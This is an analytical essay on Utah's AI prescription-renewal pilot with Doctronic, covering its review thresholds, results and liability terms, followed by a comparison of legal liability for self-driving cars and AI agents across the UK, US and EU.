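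The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. Read literally, the agreement would let the system leave phase 1 after 250 patients, however often doctors disagreed with it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter rule that the office introduced later. Each group of medications now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Becker's had already reported a threshold of 250 per medication class in January 2026, although the signed text counts 250 patients in total.

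The agreement doesn't specify what would send the system back a phase. The office can demand a plan for fixing a problem and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A milder step written into the agreement would be useful, such as returning one group of drugs to phase 1 after a serious error.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The later percentages have different denominators, so the table converts them to a common one.

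| AI's decision | Doctor's opinion | Share of that decision | Per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agreed | 91% | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 9% | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 69% | 193 |
| Escalate | Found it overcautious | 31% | 87 |

TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare both give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 200 recommended renewals, for example, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 86% to 95%.

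Doctors who questioned the 65 renewals often wanted to see a laboratory result first, so the renewals were not necessarily dangerous. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the three-month update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said that Doctronic had rated the risk in its reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers also found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

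A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* concludes that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

The second reviews don't establish this because, as Fierce Healthcare describes them, they covered only the cases that the first doctor had questioned. They could therefore raise the AI's score but never lower it. The first doctor approved 91 of every 100 recommendations. If the second doctor had also read those 91 and questioned six, both doctors would have accepted only 85. To find out how often doctors agree, the state needs second opinions on a random sample of all cases.

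The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, who may be reluctant to find fault with their company's product. The state has started an independent review. It should check the information the AI gathered, because the doctors relied on it to judge each renewal. If a patient forgets to mention a new drug and the chatbot's questions don't uncover it, the doctor and the AI can both approve a dangerous combination, and the case counts as agreement. An independent doctor could call a random sample of patients and take their histories again, without seeing the AI's version.

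Agreement between doctors and the AI does not measure patients' health. After three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may never hear about a patient who takes a renewed blood thinner and goes to hospital with a bleed. To find such cases, it would have to contact patients some weeks after each renewal.

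The potential benefit is large. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But many of the pilot's patients might have gotten their renewals elsewhere. A fair test would compare their missed doses and hospital visits with those of similar patients who used the ordinary route.

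Before the pilot, the main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz co-wrote the study. It is weak evidence for renewals, because urgent care involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a patient has done on a drug over months. The pilot's results do not support Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

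Oskowitz has also said that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations overcautious. The office said it was in no hurry for this change. A looser system would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary delay, but it might also approve some of the 193 cases that doctors thought it was right to escalate. The earlier reviews would then be of a version that patients no longer use.

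### How much 250 reviews can show

Even 250 reviews without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. The pilot's doctors questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so this limit can apply only to a narrower kind of error, such as a renewal that would have seriously harmed the patient. After another 1,000 reviews without such an error in phase 2, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

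These numbers are too small to reveal rare harm. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious injury that a careful doctor would have prevented. Doctors would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one such case in 250 reviews, and a 12% chance in 1,250. To rule out a rate higher than one in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a case. If the service grew to 500,000 renewals a year, there would be 50 serious injuries a year at that rate.

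Counting reviews separately for each medication group helps by raising the number required. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors have to review 250 prescriptions in each class, or 2,250 in total, before the whole list can advance. But the drugs within a class differ greatly. The class for inflammation and pain contains about 50 drugs, including the allergy drug cetirizine, a mouthwash, asthma inhalers, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. Its 250 reviews would average five per drug, and a rarely prescribed drug might get none. Even if five reviews of a drug find no errors, its error rate could still be 45%.

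Grouping drugs by what can go wrong would be better. Blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs can cause bleeding, and several blood pressure drugs depend on healthy kidneys. Reviews of one drug would then provide evidence about others in its group, because renewing any of them requires the same questions and checks for the same warning signs.

Doctronic could also test rare dangers with invented patients, putting no real patient at risk, much as a car company stages encounters with school buses. Testers could write 600 cases in which a patient on apixaban mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and vary the wording and when in the conversation the patient mentions them. If the system escalated all 600, the upper limit on its rate of missing this sign would be 0.5%. The memo proposes that the system ask patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel about bleeding, newly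 started painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor after any "yes", which would make such tests easier.

### The critics and the state's answers

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

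The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It answered that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the system does assess each patient, and that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. It also objected that the 11 of 14 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting. The reply deals well with the risk to patients in phase 1 but is much weaker on phases 2 and 3, when that doctor is no longer there to stop a renewal. It promises that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before those phases, but does not define the term.

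The dispute still led the state to form a joint working group with the board and remove two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The memo had proposed removing flecainide after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of its type.

Other doctors doubt that software can notice what a clinician notices. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal. A clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. The chatbot asks about symptoms every time, which a busy doctor approving a queue of requests may not do, but it can't see a rash over text. Doctronic's strength is likely to be consistency, and the independent review could measure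 whether that makes up for what it can't observe.

In her *JAMA Health Forum* commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, she also criticises the limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions of accountability, and calls for independent evaluation and public reporting. The state has since published results and begun an outside evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group.

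The agreement does little to address her warning about "scope creep", which is that once a state has accepted an AI system, the company can change it substantially with far less scrutiny. The agreement confines Doctronic to the service it proposed, but the office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. Doctronic also plans to update the system regularly and train it on clinical outcomes, with no requirement to repeat the reviews afterwards. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Unlike a new version of the software, a new drug group would presumably have to start in phase 1.

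### Malpractice cover and the name on the prescription

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. The signed agreement contains no insurance clause. According to the office's FAQ, participants must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure before they enrol a patient. Neither document sets a minimum amount, and self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay them.

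However, when the office reviewed the company's terms of service in May 2026, they stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its slides for the board list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot, and according to the FAQ, companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

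The role of the doctor named on the prescription is still unclear. According to the FAQ, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber. In phase 3, most prescriptions would carry the name of a doctor who had never read them. The agreement leaves all legal remedies in place, so an injured patient could still sue, but it doesn't specify how a court should divide responsibility between that doctor and the company.

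### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the partnership began, and no later phase is on record. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires a decision. Neither the FAQ nor two early-November accounts of Utah's newer pilots mention an extension, so it is uncertain whether Doctronic can still renew prescriptions under the agreement.

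The delay shows that the time limit conflicts with the need to gather enough evidence. Requiring 250 prescriptions in every group protects patients better than requiring 250 in total, but a group with few prescriptions may not reach that number within a year. If the state extends the pilot for that reason, it should publish the count for each group so that outsiders can see whether the delay comes from too few patients or too little agreement.

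### Utah's other pilots

Utah has signed agreements with four more companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced on 5 October 2026, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers for one of them, Nolla Health. The fourth company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

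| Company | What the AI may do | Review before release | Condition for less review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions per medication group | Office's approval; no pass mark in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
| August AI | Renew maintenance drugs for stable adults | All refills in the first phase | Benchmarks and written approval |
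| Nolla Health | Assess acne and prescribe eight topical drugs | First 100 patients, by two doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Expect Fitness | Draft pelvic-floor exercise plans | All plans in the first phase, by physical therapists | Benchmarks and written approval |

Legion's rules are the strictest on agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. The first phase therefore allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass that phase about 89% of the time, while one with a rate of 4% would pass about 3% of the time. Legion's system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must stop and call a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

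Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's test whether the state counted the 91% from the first reviewer or the 97% after the second. They would pass Nolla's test only if the state counted the 97%. An agreement therefore has to define whose opinion counts before the reviews begin.

Nolla's AI has more freedom than Doctronic's because it can start a treatment, but creams and gels for acne carry much less risk than blood thinners. Nolla's AI scores acne from photographs of the face and must not treat minors, pregnant patients or severe cases. After the first 100 patients, doctors review the next 400 weekly, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The AI must not miss any hard stops, but the strength of this test depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only ten of the first 100 should have, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

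Two features of the Nolla pilot would improve Doctronic's. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Under the state's written rule for its diagnosis and treatment pilots, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review.

### Licences for clinical AI

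Agreements with single companies take a lot of work, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. One long-term model in the slides is based on how doctors qualify. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline it afterwards. Other options would keep the AI under a doctor's supervision, require structured clinical trials, or monitor each system throughout its use. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework, with common standards for when an AI system is ready to practise.

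Residency is a suitable model for staged release because trainee doctors also earn independence under supervision. The comparison is weaker after graduation, because a faulty update can affect all of an AI system's patients on the same day, whereas a licensed doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. If a doctor's licence is suspended, those patients can see other doctors, but suspending a widely used AI system could leave thousands of people without renewals at once. A licensing authority would therefore have to decide which updates require a system to repeat its residency, and who would renew prescriptions in the meantime.

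## Who is liable at each stage

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves open how a court should divide responsibility between the company and the doctor named on a prescription. The law is more developed for vehicles, because fully and partly self-driving cars have already killed people. Liability depends on what the human was supposed to be doing at the time, so it changes as a system moves from one stage to the next.

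### Four separate questions

Asking who is liable for a crash can mean asking who committed an offence, who has to compensate the victim, who can then reclaim that money from someone else, or who loses permission to run the vehicles. The answers can differ within a single case. After the Tempe crash, the state of Arizona prosecuted the safety driver, Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the governor suspended Uber's permission to test.

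Claims for compensation rest mainly on four legal doctrines:

- **Negligence** makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.
- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect in its product causes.
- **Strict liability** makes someone pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.
- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work.

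Product liability and negligence overlap. Product liability is often strict in theory, but courts usually decide whether a car's design is defective by asking whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

This section compares liability for one crash at four stages of release. A car drives into a closed freeway lane at night, without issuing a takeover request, and injures a road worker. The worker's losses come to $1 million, or £1 million if the crash happens in Britain. The car makes the same mistake at each stage, and only the human's job changes.

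### Constant supervision

A supervisor who has to watch the road is supposed to notice a road closure and steer away. If the supervisor was looking at a phone instead, they are the obvious person to prosecute.

In the Tempe case, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis in March 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

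The NTSB had criticised decisions that many people at Uber made over several months, such as cutting the crew to one and rarely reviewing the camera footage. A prosecutor finds it much easier to prove that one person looked at a phone on one night. The outcome of the criminal case is therefore weak evidence of how much Uber and the driver each contributed to the death.

Compensation is simpler if the supervisor is an employee. The injured road worker can claim the full $1 million from the company, because it is vicariously liable for its safety driver and may have been negligent itself. The company might have a right to reclaim some of the money from the driver, but few drivers could pay it.

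A customer who supervises a car is not the manufacturer's employee, so the division of blame affects how much the victim receives. The leading American case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

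Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The table applies those shares to the losses, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett puts at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

| Millions of dollars | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
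| Whole loss | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's 33% | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover any part of McGee's $86 million share that he cannot pay. Very few private motorists could pay that much. If a jury divided the blame for the road worker's injuries in the same way, the manufacturer would owe $330,000, and whether the worker received the other $670,000 would depend on the driver's insurance and savings.

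The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot could operate, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee alone. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it.

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups, supports Tesla. The groups say McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They call the verdict an "innovation tax", arguing that Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by leaving Autopilot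 out of the car.

This objection has some force. A driver-assistance feature may prevent ten crashes for each one it contributes to, but the manufacturer pays for that one and gets no credit in court for the ten it prevented. Buyers will pay for their own safety, but probably less for the safety of strangers at the roadside, so full liability could keep some useful features off the market.

However, Florida law doesn't require a car to prevent every crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains that courts there use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A manufacturer that adds assistance along with reasonable safeguards can therefore defend itself against claims over the remaining crashes. The dispute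 is about which safeguards consumers could expect, or Tesla could reasonably have added, in 2019. The Chamber says that the three features were not industry custom, but General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and software that limited it to mapped highways. That weakens the Chamber's argument on two of the features, though it doesn't prove that either one would have made McGee look up.

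Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. Florida caps them at three times the compensation. The Chamber calculates the cap from Tesla's own $42.6 million share, for a maximum of about $128 million, while the trial judge calculated it from the whole $129 million loss. In 2025, a Florida appeals court also rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

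The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's marketing and defects contributed to the crash. According to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, they argue that Tesla misled the driver about the system's safety. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict.

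### Takeover on request

A Level 3 attendant may stop watching the road, so it would be unfair to prosecute that person for missing a closed lane. Britain has written this principle into Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), though the law has yet to take full effect.

The user-in-charge, who sits in the car and could take control but isn't driving, commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. In the example, the car entered the closed lane without issuing a transition demand, so the user would be immune even if they were reading a book when the car hit the worker.

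If the car does issue a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, which is the time the car gives the user to take over. The Act requires this period to be long enough but doesn't set a number of seconds. The ten seconds used in the table is an assumption.

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Is the user immune? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The car, still driving itself, hits the worker | Yes |
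| 8 | The user takes over, and the car hits the worker because of where it was heading | Yes, unless the user then drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have |
| 12 | The user hasn't responded, and the car continues into the closed lane | Yes, because the car had to deal safely with a user who didn't respond |
| 12 | The user hasn't responded, and the car makes a safe stop but illegally blocks the road | No |

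Immunity covers only the driving. Police can still charge a user who is drunk or has no licence. A user also loses immunity by tampering with the equipment to engage the system on a road where the government hasn't authorised it.

The user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If it had ended, they need only present enough evidence to suggest that the car then failed to respond safely, and the prosecution has to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. The case will often depend on the car's log, so the user needs access to it.

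A different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. Its first part, *Automated vehicles* (2022), makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The road worker doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If the worker's own carelessness contributed 20% to the accident, the insurer pays £800,000 instead of £1 million.

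The person in the car can usually claim from the insurer as well, but not if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate, for instance in conditions it couldn't handle. The policy can also exclude an owner's injuries if they result directly from a failure to install an update that the owner knew was safety-critical.

After paying the worker, the insurer can claim the money from anyone else who would have been liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer must then prove the defect, which the worker did not have to do. It is much better able to do this than one injured person because it has lawyers, engineers and many similar claims to compare.

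But an insurer won't pursue every claim against a manufacturer. If a software defect causes £20,000 of damage and the expert evidence costs £100,000, it is cheaper for the insurer to cover the damage and raise premiums. Car owners would then pay for the manufacturer's mistake, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix it. Insurers could reduce this problem by combining many small claims over the same fault or by charging more to insure the car models that cause them. The government can also require manufacturers to share data with insurers.

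### A remote attendant

Now suppose nobody is in the driver's seat. The car detects cones, can't determine whether the lane is closed, and contacts a remote assistant, who wrongly tells it to continue.

In Britain, the immunity for a user-in-charge covers only a person inside the vehicle, so it doesn't apply to the assistant. Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead makes two organisations responsible for the journey. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally, and the licensed operator has it for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

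If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can impose three civil sanctions on the authorised entity:

- A **compliance notice** requires it to take steps to prevent similar violations.
- A **redress notice** requires it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users, and can order it to pay them.
- A **monetary penalty** requires it to pay the government.

The entity avoids these sanctions if a breach of the operator's duties "wholly caused" the violation, and the government can then sanction the operator. In the example, the assistant gave the wrong answer, but the software also failed to recognise a closed lane, so the breach didn't wholly cause the violation and the entity would probably remain responsible. This division could cause long disputes if a taxi firm operates cars that run someone else's software, but it makes little difference if one company holds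 both roles, as Waymo does in America.

In Britain, the insurer would still pay the road worker, because the car was driving itself. California has no equivalent rule, so the worker would have to claim against the company. The company is vicariously liable if the assistant is its employee and was negligent. If the assistant works for a contractor, the company may argue that the contractor should pay, and the worker may have to show that the company itself was careless, for example by giving one assistant too many cars. A state could avoid this dispute by making the permit holder liable for its remote staff, whoever employs them.

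If a remote driver had been steering instead, a prosecutor could presumably treat that person's careless driving much as if they had been in the driver's seat of the car.

### Nobody involved in the decision

In the last version of the crash, the car enters the lane without alerting anyone. No human made a mistake that night, so there is nobody to charge with careless driving.

California police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The DMV can use these notices as a record of violations when it decides whether to restrict a permit, but the statute that created them doesn't attach a fine. Losing permission to drive on freeways costs a large company far more than any traffic fine would, but a single illegal turn has almost no consequence for the company unless the DMV acts on it. Britain can impose monetary penalties for such violations.

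The British Act makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it must provide. Suppose a company knows that its cars enter closed lanes and leaves this out of a required report. If one of the cars then kills a road worker in a closed lane, a person convicted of the aggravated offence can get up to 14 years in prison. Senior managers who consent to false reporting or withholding also commit an offence. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

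Under these offences, people are criminally liable for deciding to hide a danger when they had time to think. An honest company whose car kills someone would not commit them, although other criminal law, such as corporate manslaughter, might still apply.

Even at this stage, Britain requires a human organisation to oversee the car. Using a vehicle with nobody able to control it is a crime unless its self-driving feature is authorised and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If an unauthorised journey causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

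The road worker's claim is simplest in Britain, where the insurer pays as before. In California, the worker has to prove that the company was negligent or the car defective, which may require expert evidence about software that only the company fully understands. Removing the human takes away the easiest person to blame, so a victim can be worse off unless the law makes it easier to claim from the company.

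### Laws that apply at every stage

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law covers a robotaxi company, a hospital that uses a diagnostic system and a shop that uses a software agent.

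The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It removes a defence without creating a new reason to sue, so the road worker still has to prove negligence or a defect. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people.

The law therefore bars the robotaxi company from defending itself by saying that the car chose to enter the lane. The company can still argue that the road crew put the cones in the wrong place, or that a safety driver should have intervened.

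The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Four of its rules are particularly relevant to staged release:

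- If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the whole amount.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its software updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that are necessary for safety, as long as these are within its control.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so. The court can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.
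- A company cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract.

Under these rules, an injured road worker who proves that the car was defective can recover all €1 million from the manufacturer, even if an inattentive driver was mostly to blame. The manufacturer can then try to reclaim the driver's share. EU law therefore places the risk that the driver can't pay on the manufacturer, whereas Florida law leaves it with the victim. If drivers are injured by their own car, a court can reduce their compensation to reflect their own fault.

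The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a defective prescribing system could claim under it, but a firm whose purchasing agent orders the wrong goods would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

### Moving liability with an agent's autonomy

Julia Smakman, Lisa Soder and two co-authors propose a similar shift for software agents in a policy brief for Interface. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at low levels of autonomy, and developers would bear more as users lose control. They reason that whoever controls an agent's actions is usually best placed to prevent harm.

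The brief is inconsistent about when responsibility starts to shift from users to developers. Its summary makes users responsible at Levels 1 and 2 and starts the shift at Level 3, while its main text keeps users responsible through Level 3 and starts the shift at Level 4. This matters for a Level 3 agent, which makes many decisions itself but still has control points. If a bad decision by such an agent harmed a user, the user could cite the summary against the developer, and the developer could cite the main text in response.

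Interface presents its proposal as a lesson from British vehicle law, but parts of its account differ from the statutes.

| Interface's account | The statutes |
| --- | --- |
| Users are liable when they are "in charge" | The user-in-charge is the person with immunity, as the brief's own introduction correctly explains |
| The manufacturer or developer is directly liable for driving offences | The authorised entity faces civil sanctions for traffic violations, and criminal charges over safety information |
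| The 2018 Act protects users from civil claims | The insurer has to pay, but the Act leaves other people's liability unchanged |
| Both Acts use levels of autonomy | Neither uses numbered levels; the main test is whether a human needs to control or monitor the car |

Under British law, the driver remains fully responsible until the government has authorised a feature that can drive safely without monitoring, and then gains immunity while it is switched on. Criminal liability therefore doesn't move gradually away from the human as a car becomes more capable. A version of the proposal closer to this law would protect an agent's users only after an outside body had confirmed that they could stop checking its work.

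Interface acknowledges that no such authorisation exists for agents and concludes that users must take more care in choosing one. It also warns of moral hazard, which arises when people take more risks because someone else will pay. If users were never liable for a Level 5 agent, they might deploy one carelessly. Interface therefore wants neither users nor developers to be "fully off the hook". It says users should be responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent, and developers for building it safely and providing ways to control it.

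It also suggests that strict liability could suit Level 5 agents, and perhaps Level 4 agents whose built-in checks don't reduce the risk enough. This would give developers a reason to add approval steps and spending limits. But if a lower level also means less liability, developers have a reason to add approval steps that appear to give users control but do little. This would resemble the Level 2 loophole in driving, where a company's description of its product determines who has to catch the errors.

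### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger that a human will be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system and its maker, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots.

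The Tempe case fits this description only partly. The safety driver could probably have prevented or softened the crash by watching the road, so she had real control in the last few seconds. For months, however, Uber had controlled the size of the crew, the one-second braking delay and the monitoring of its drivers. Arizona prosecuted only the driver, even though both she and Uber had substantial control over the outcome.

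Other attendants have far less control. In the third phase of Utah's pilot, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never read it. That doctor could prevent harm only by refusing to take part. A remote assistant who has three seconds to judge a blurred video image can respond but may not judge it well.

The *Benavides* verdict shows that a civil jury doesn't always put all the blame on the person operating the system. The driver, McGee, was looking for his phone, but the jurors still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. They could do so because they considered the car's design as well as his behaviour.

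A court should ask what each party could have done to prevent this kind of harm, when they could have done it, and what they knew at the time. "Liability follows control" is too vague to be a rule. For an attendant, the court should check whether they had the information, time and authority to intervene. For the company, it should consider every staffing and design decision that made a lapse more likely.

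### Charging whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists have a related principle that doesn't depend on blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent them.

Suppose a fault in how the software handles closed lanes causes ten crashes a year among a manufacturer's 5,000 cars, each costing $1 million. The manufacturer can prevent nine of the crashes by spending $4 million a year on better software. The owners can prevent four by all watching the road more closely. If each owner would pay $1,000 a year to avoid that extra effort, it costs them $5 million a year in total.

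| Who pays for the crashes | What they do | Prevention | Crashes | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners pay everything | Nothing, because watching costs $5 million and saves $4 million | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| The manufacturer pays everything | The manufacturer improves the software | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Owners pay 67%, the manufacturer 33% | Nothing, because the software costs the manufacturer $4 million and saves it $3 million | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

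The third row shows how dividing the blame can leave nobody with enough reason to act. The software prevents $9 million of harm for $4 million, so it is well worth buying, but the manufacturer will buy it only if it pays for at least 44% of the crashes. A jury may be right that the driver was mostly at fault, and the software defect may still go unfixed as a result of its verdict.

Punitive damages can make up for this, though Florida law bases them on the defendant's misconduct, not on such a calculation. Tesla's $243 million is about 1.9 times the whole loss in *Benavides*. If Tesla had to pay that multiple in about half of comparable crashes, its average payment would roughly equal the harm. If it had to pay in nearly all of them, the average would be almost double the harm. Insurance Journal notes that earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features ended without a trial, so public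 verdicts cannot show which scenario is closer to the truth.

The owner can sometimes prevent an accident more easily than the manufacturer. An owner can install a free safety update in a few minutes, and nobody else may be able to do it if the car requires the owner's consent. The British insurance rules are sensible here because the injured road worker still gets paid, but the insurer can, as far as the policy allows, recover money from an insured person who should have known that an update was critical.

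A weakness of the principle is that courts rarely know the figures. The manufacturer has the best estimate of what better software would cost but has little reason to share it. Regulators could collect this information after each recall, when the company has just paid for the repair.

### The token human

A company has a reason to keep a human nominally in charge if doing so reduces what it pays. In the example above, the ten crashes cost $10 million a year. If the cars had no driver, the manufacturer might have to pay all of it. If it tells owners to supervise and juries assign them 67% of the blame, it pays $3.3 million. The instruction then saves the manufacturer $6.7 million a year, even if the owners never catch an error.

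Shifting liability to the human works much less well for a company when the humans are its employees, because vicarious liability makes the company responsible for their share of the damages, and it also has to pay their salaries. The risk of such a shift is therefore greatest when the human is a customer, an outside contractor or a professional with separate insurance, such as a doctor. An employee can still take the criminal blame, as in Tempe.

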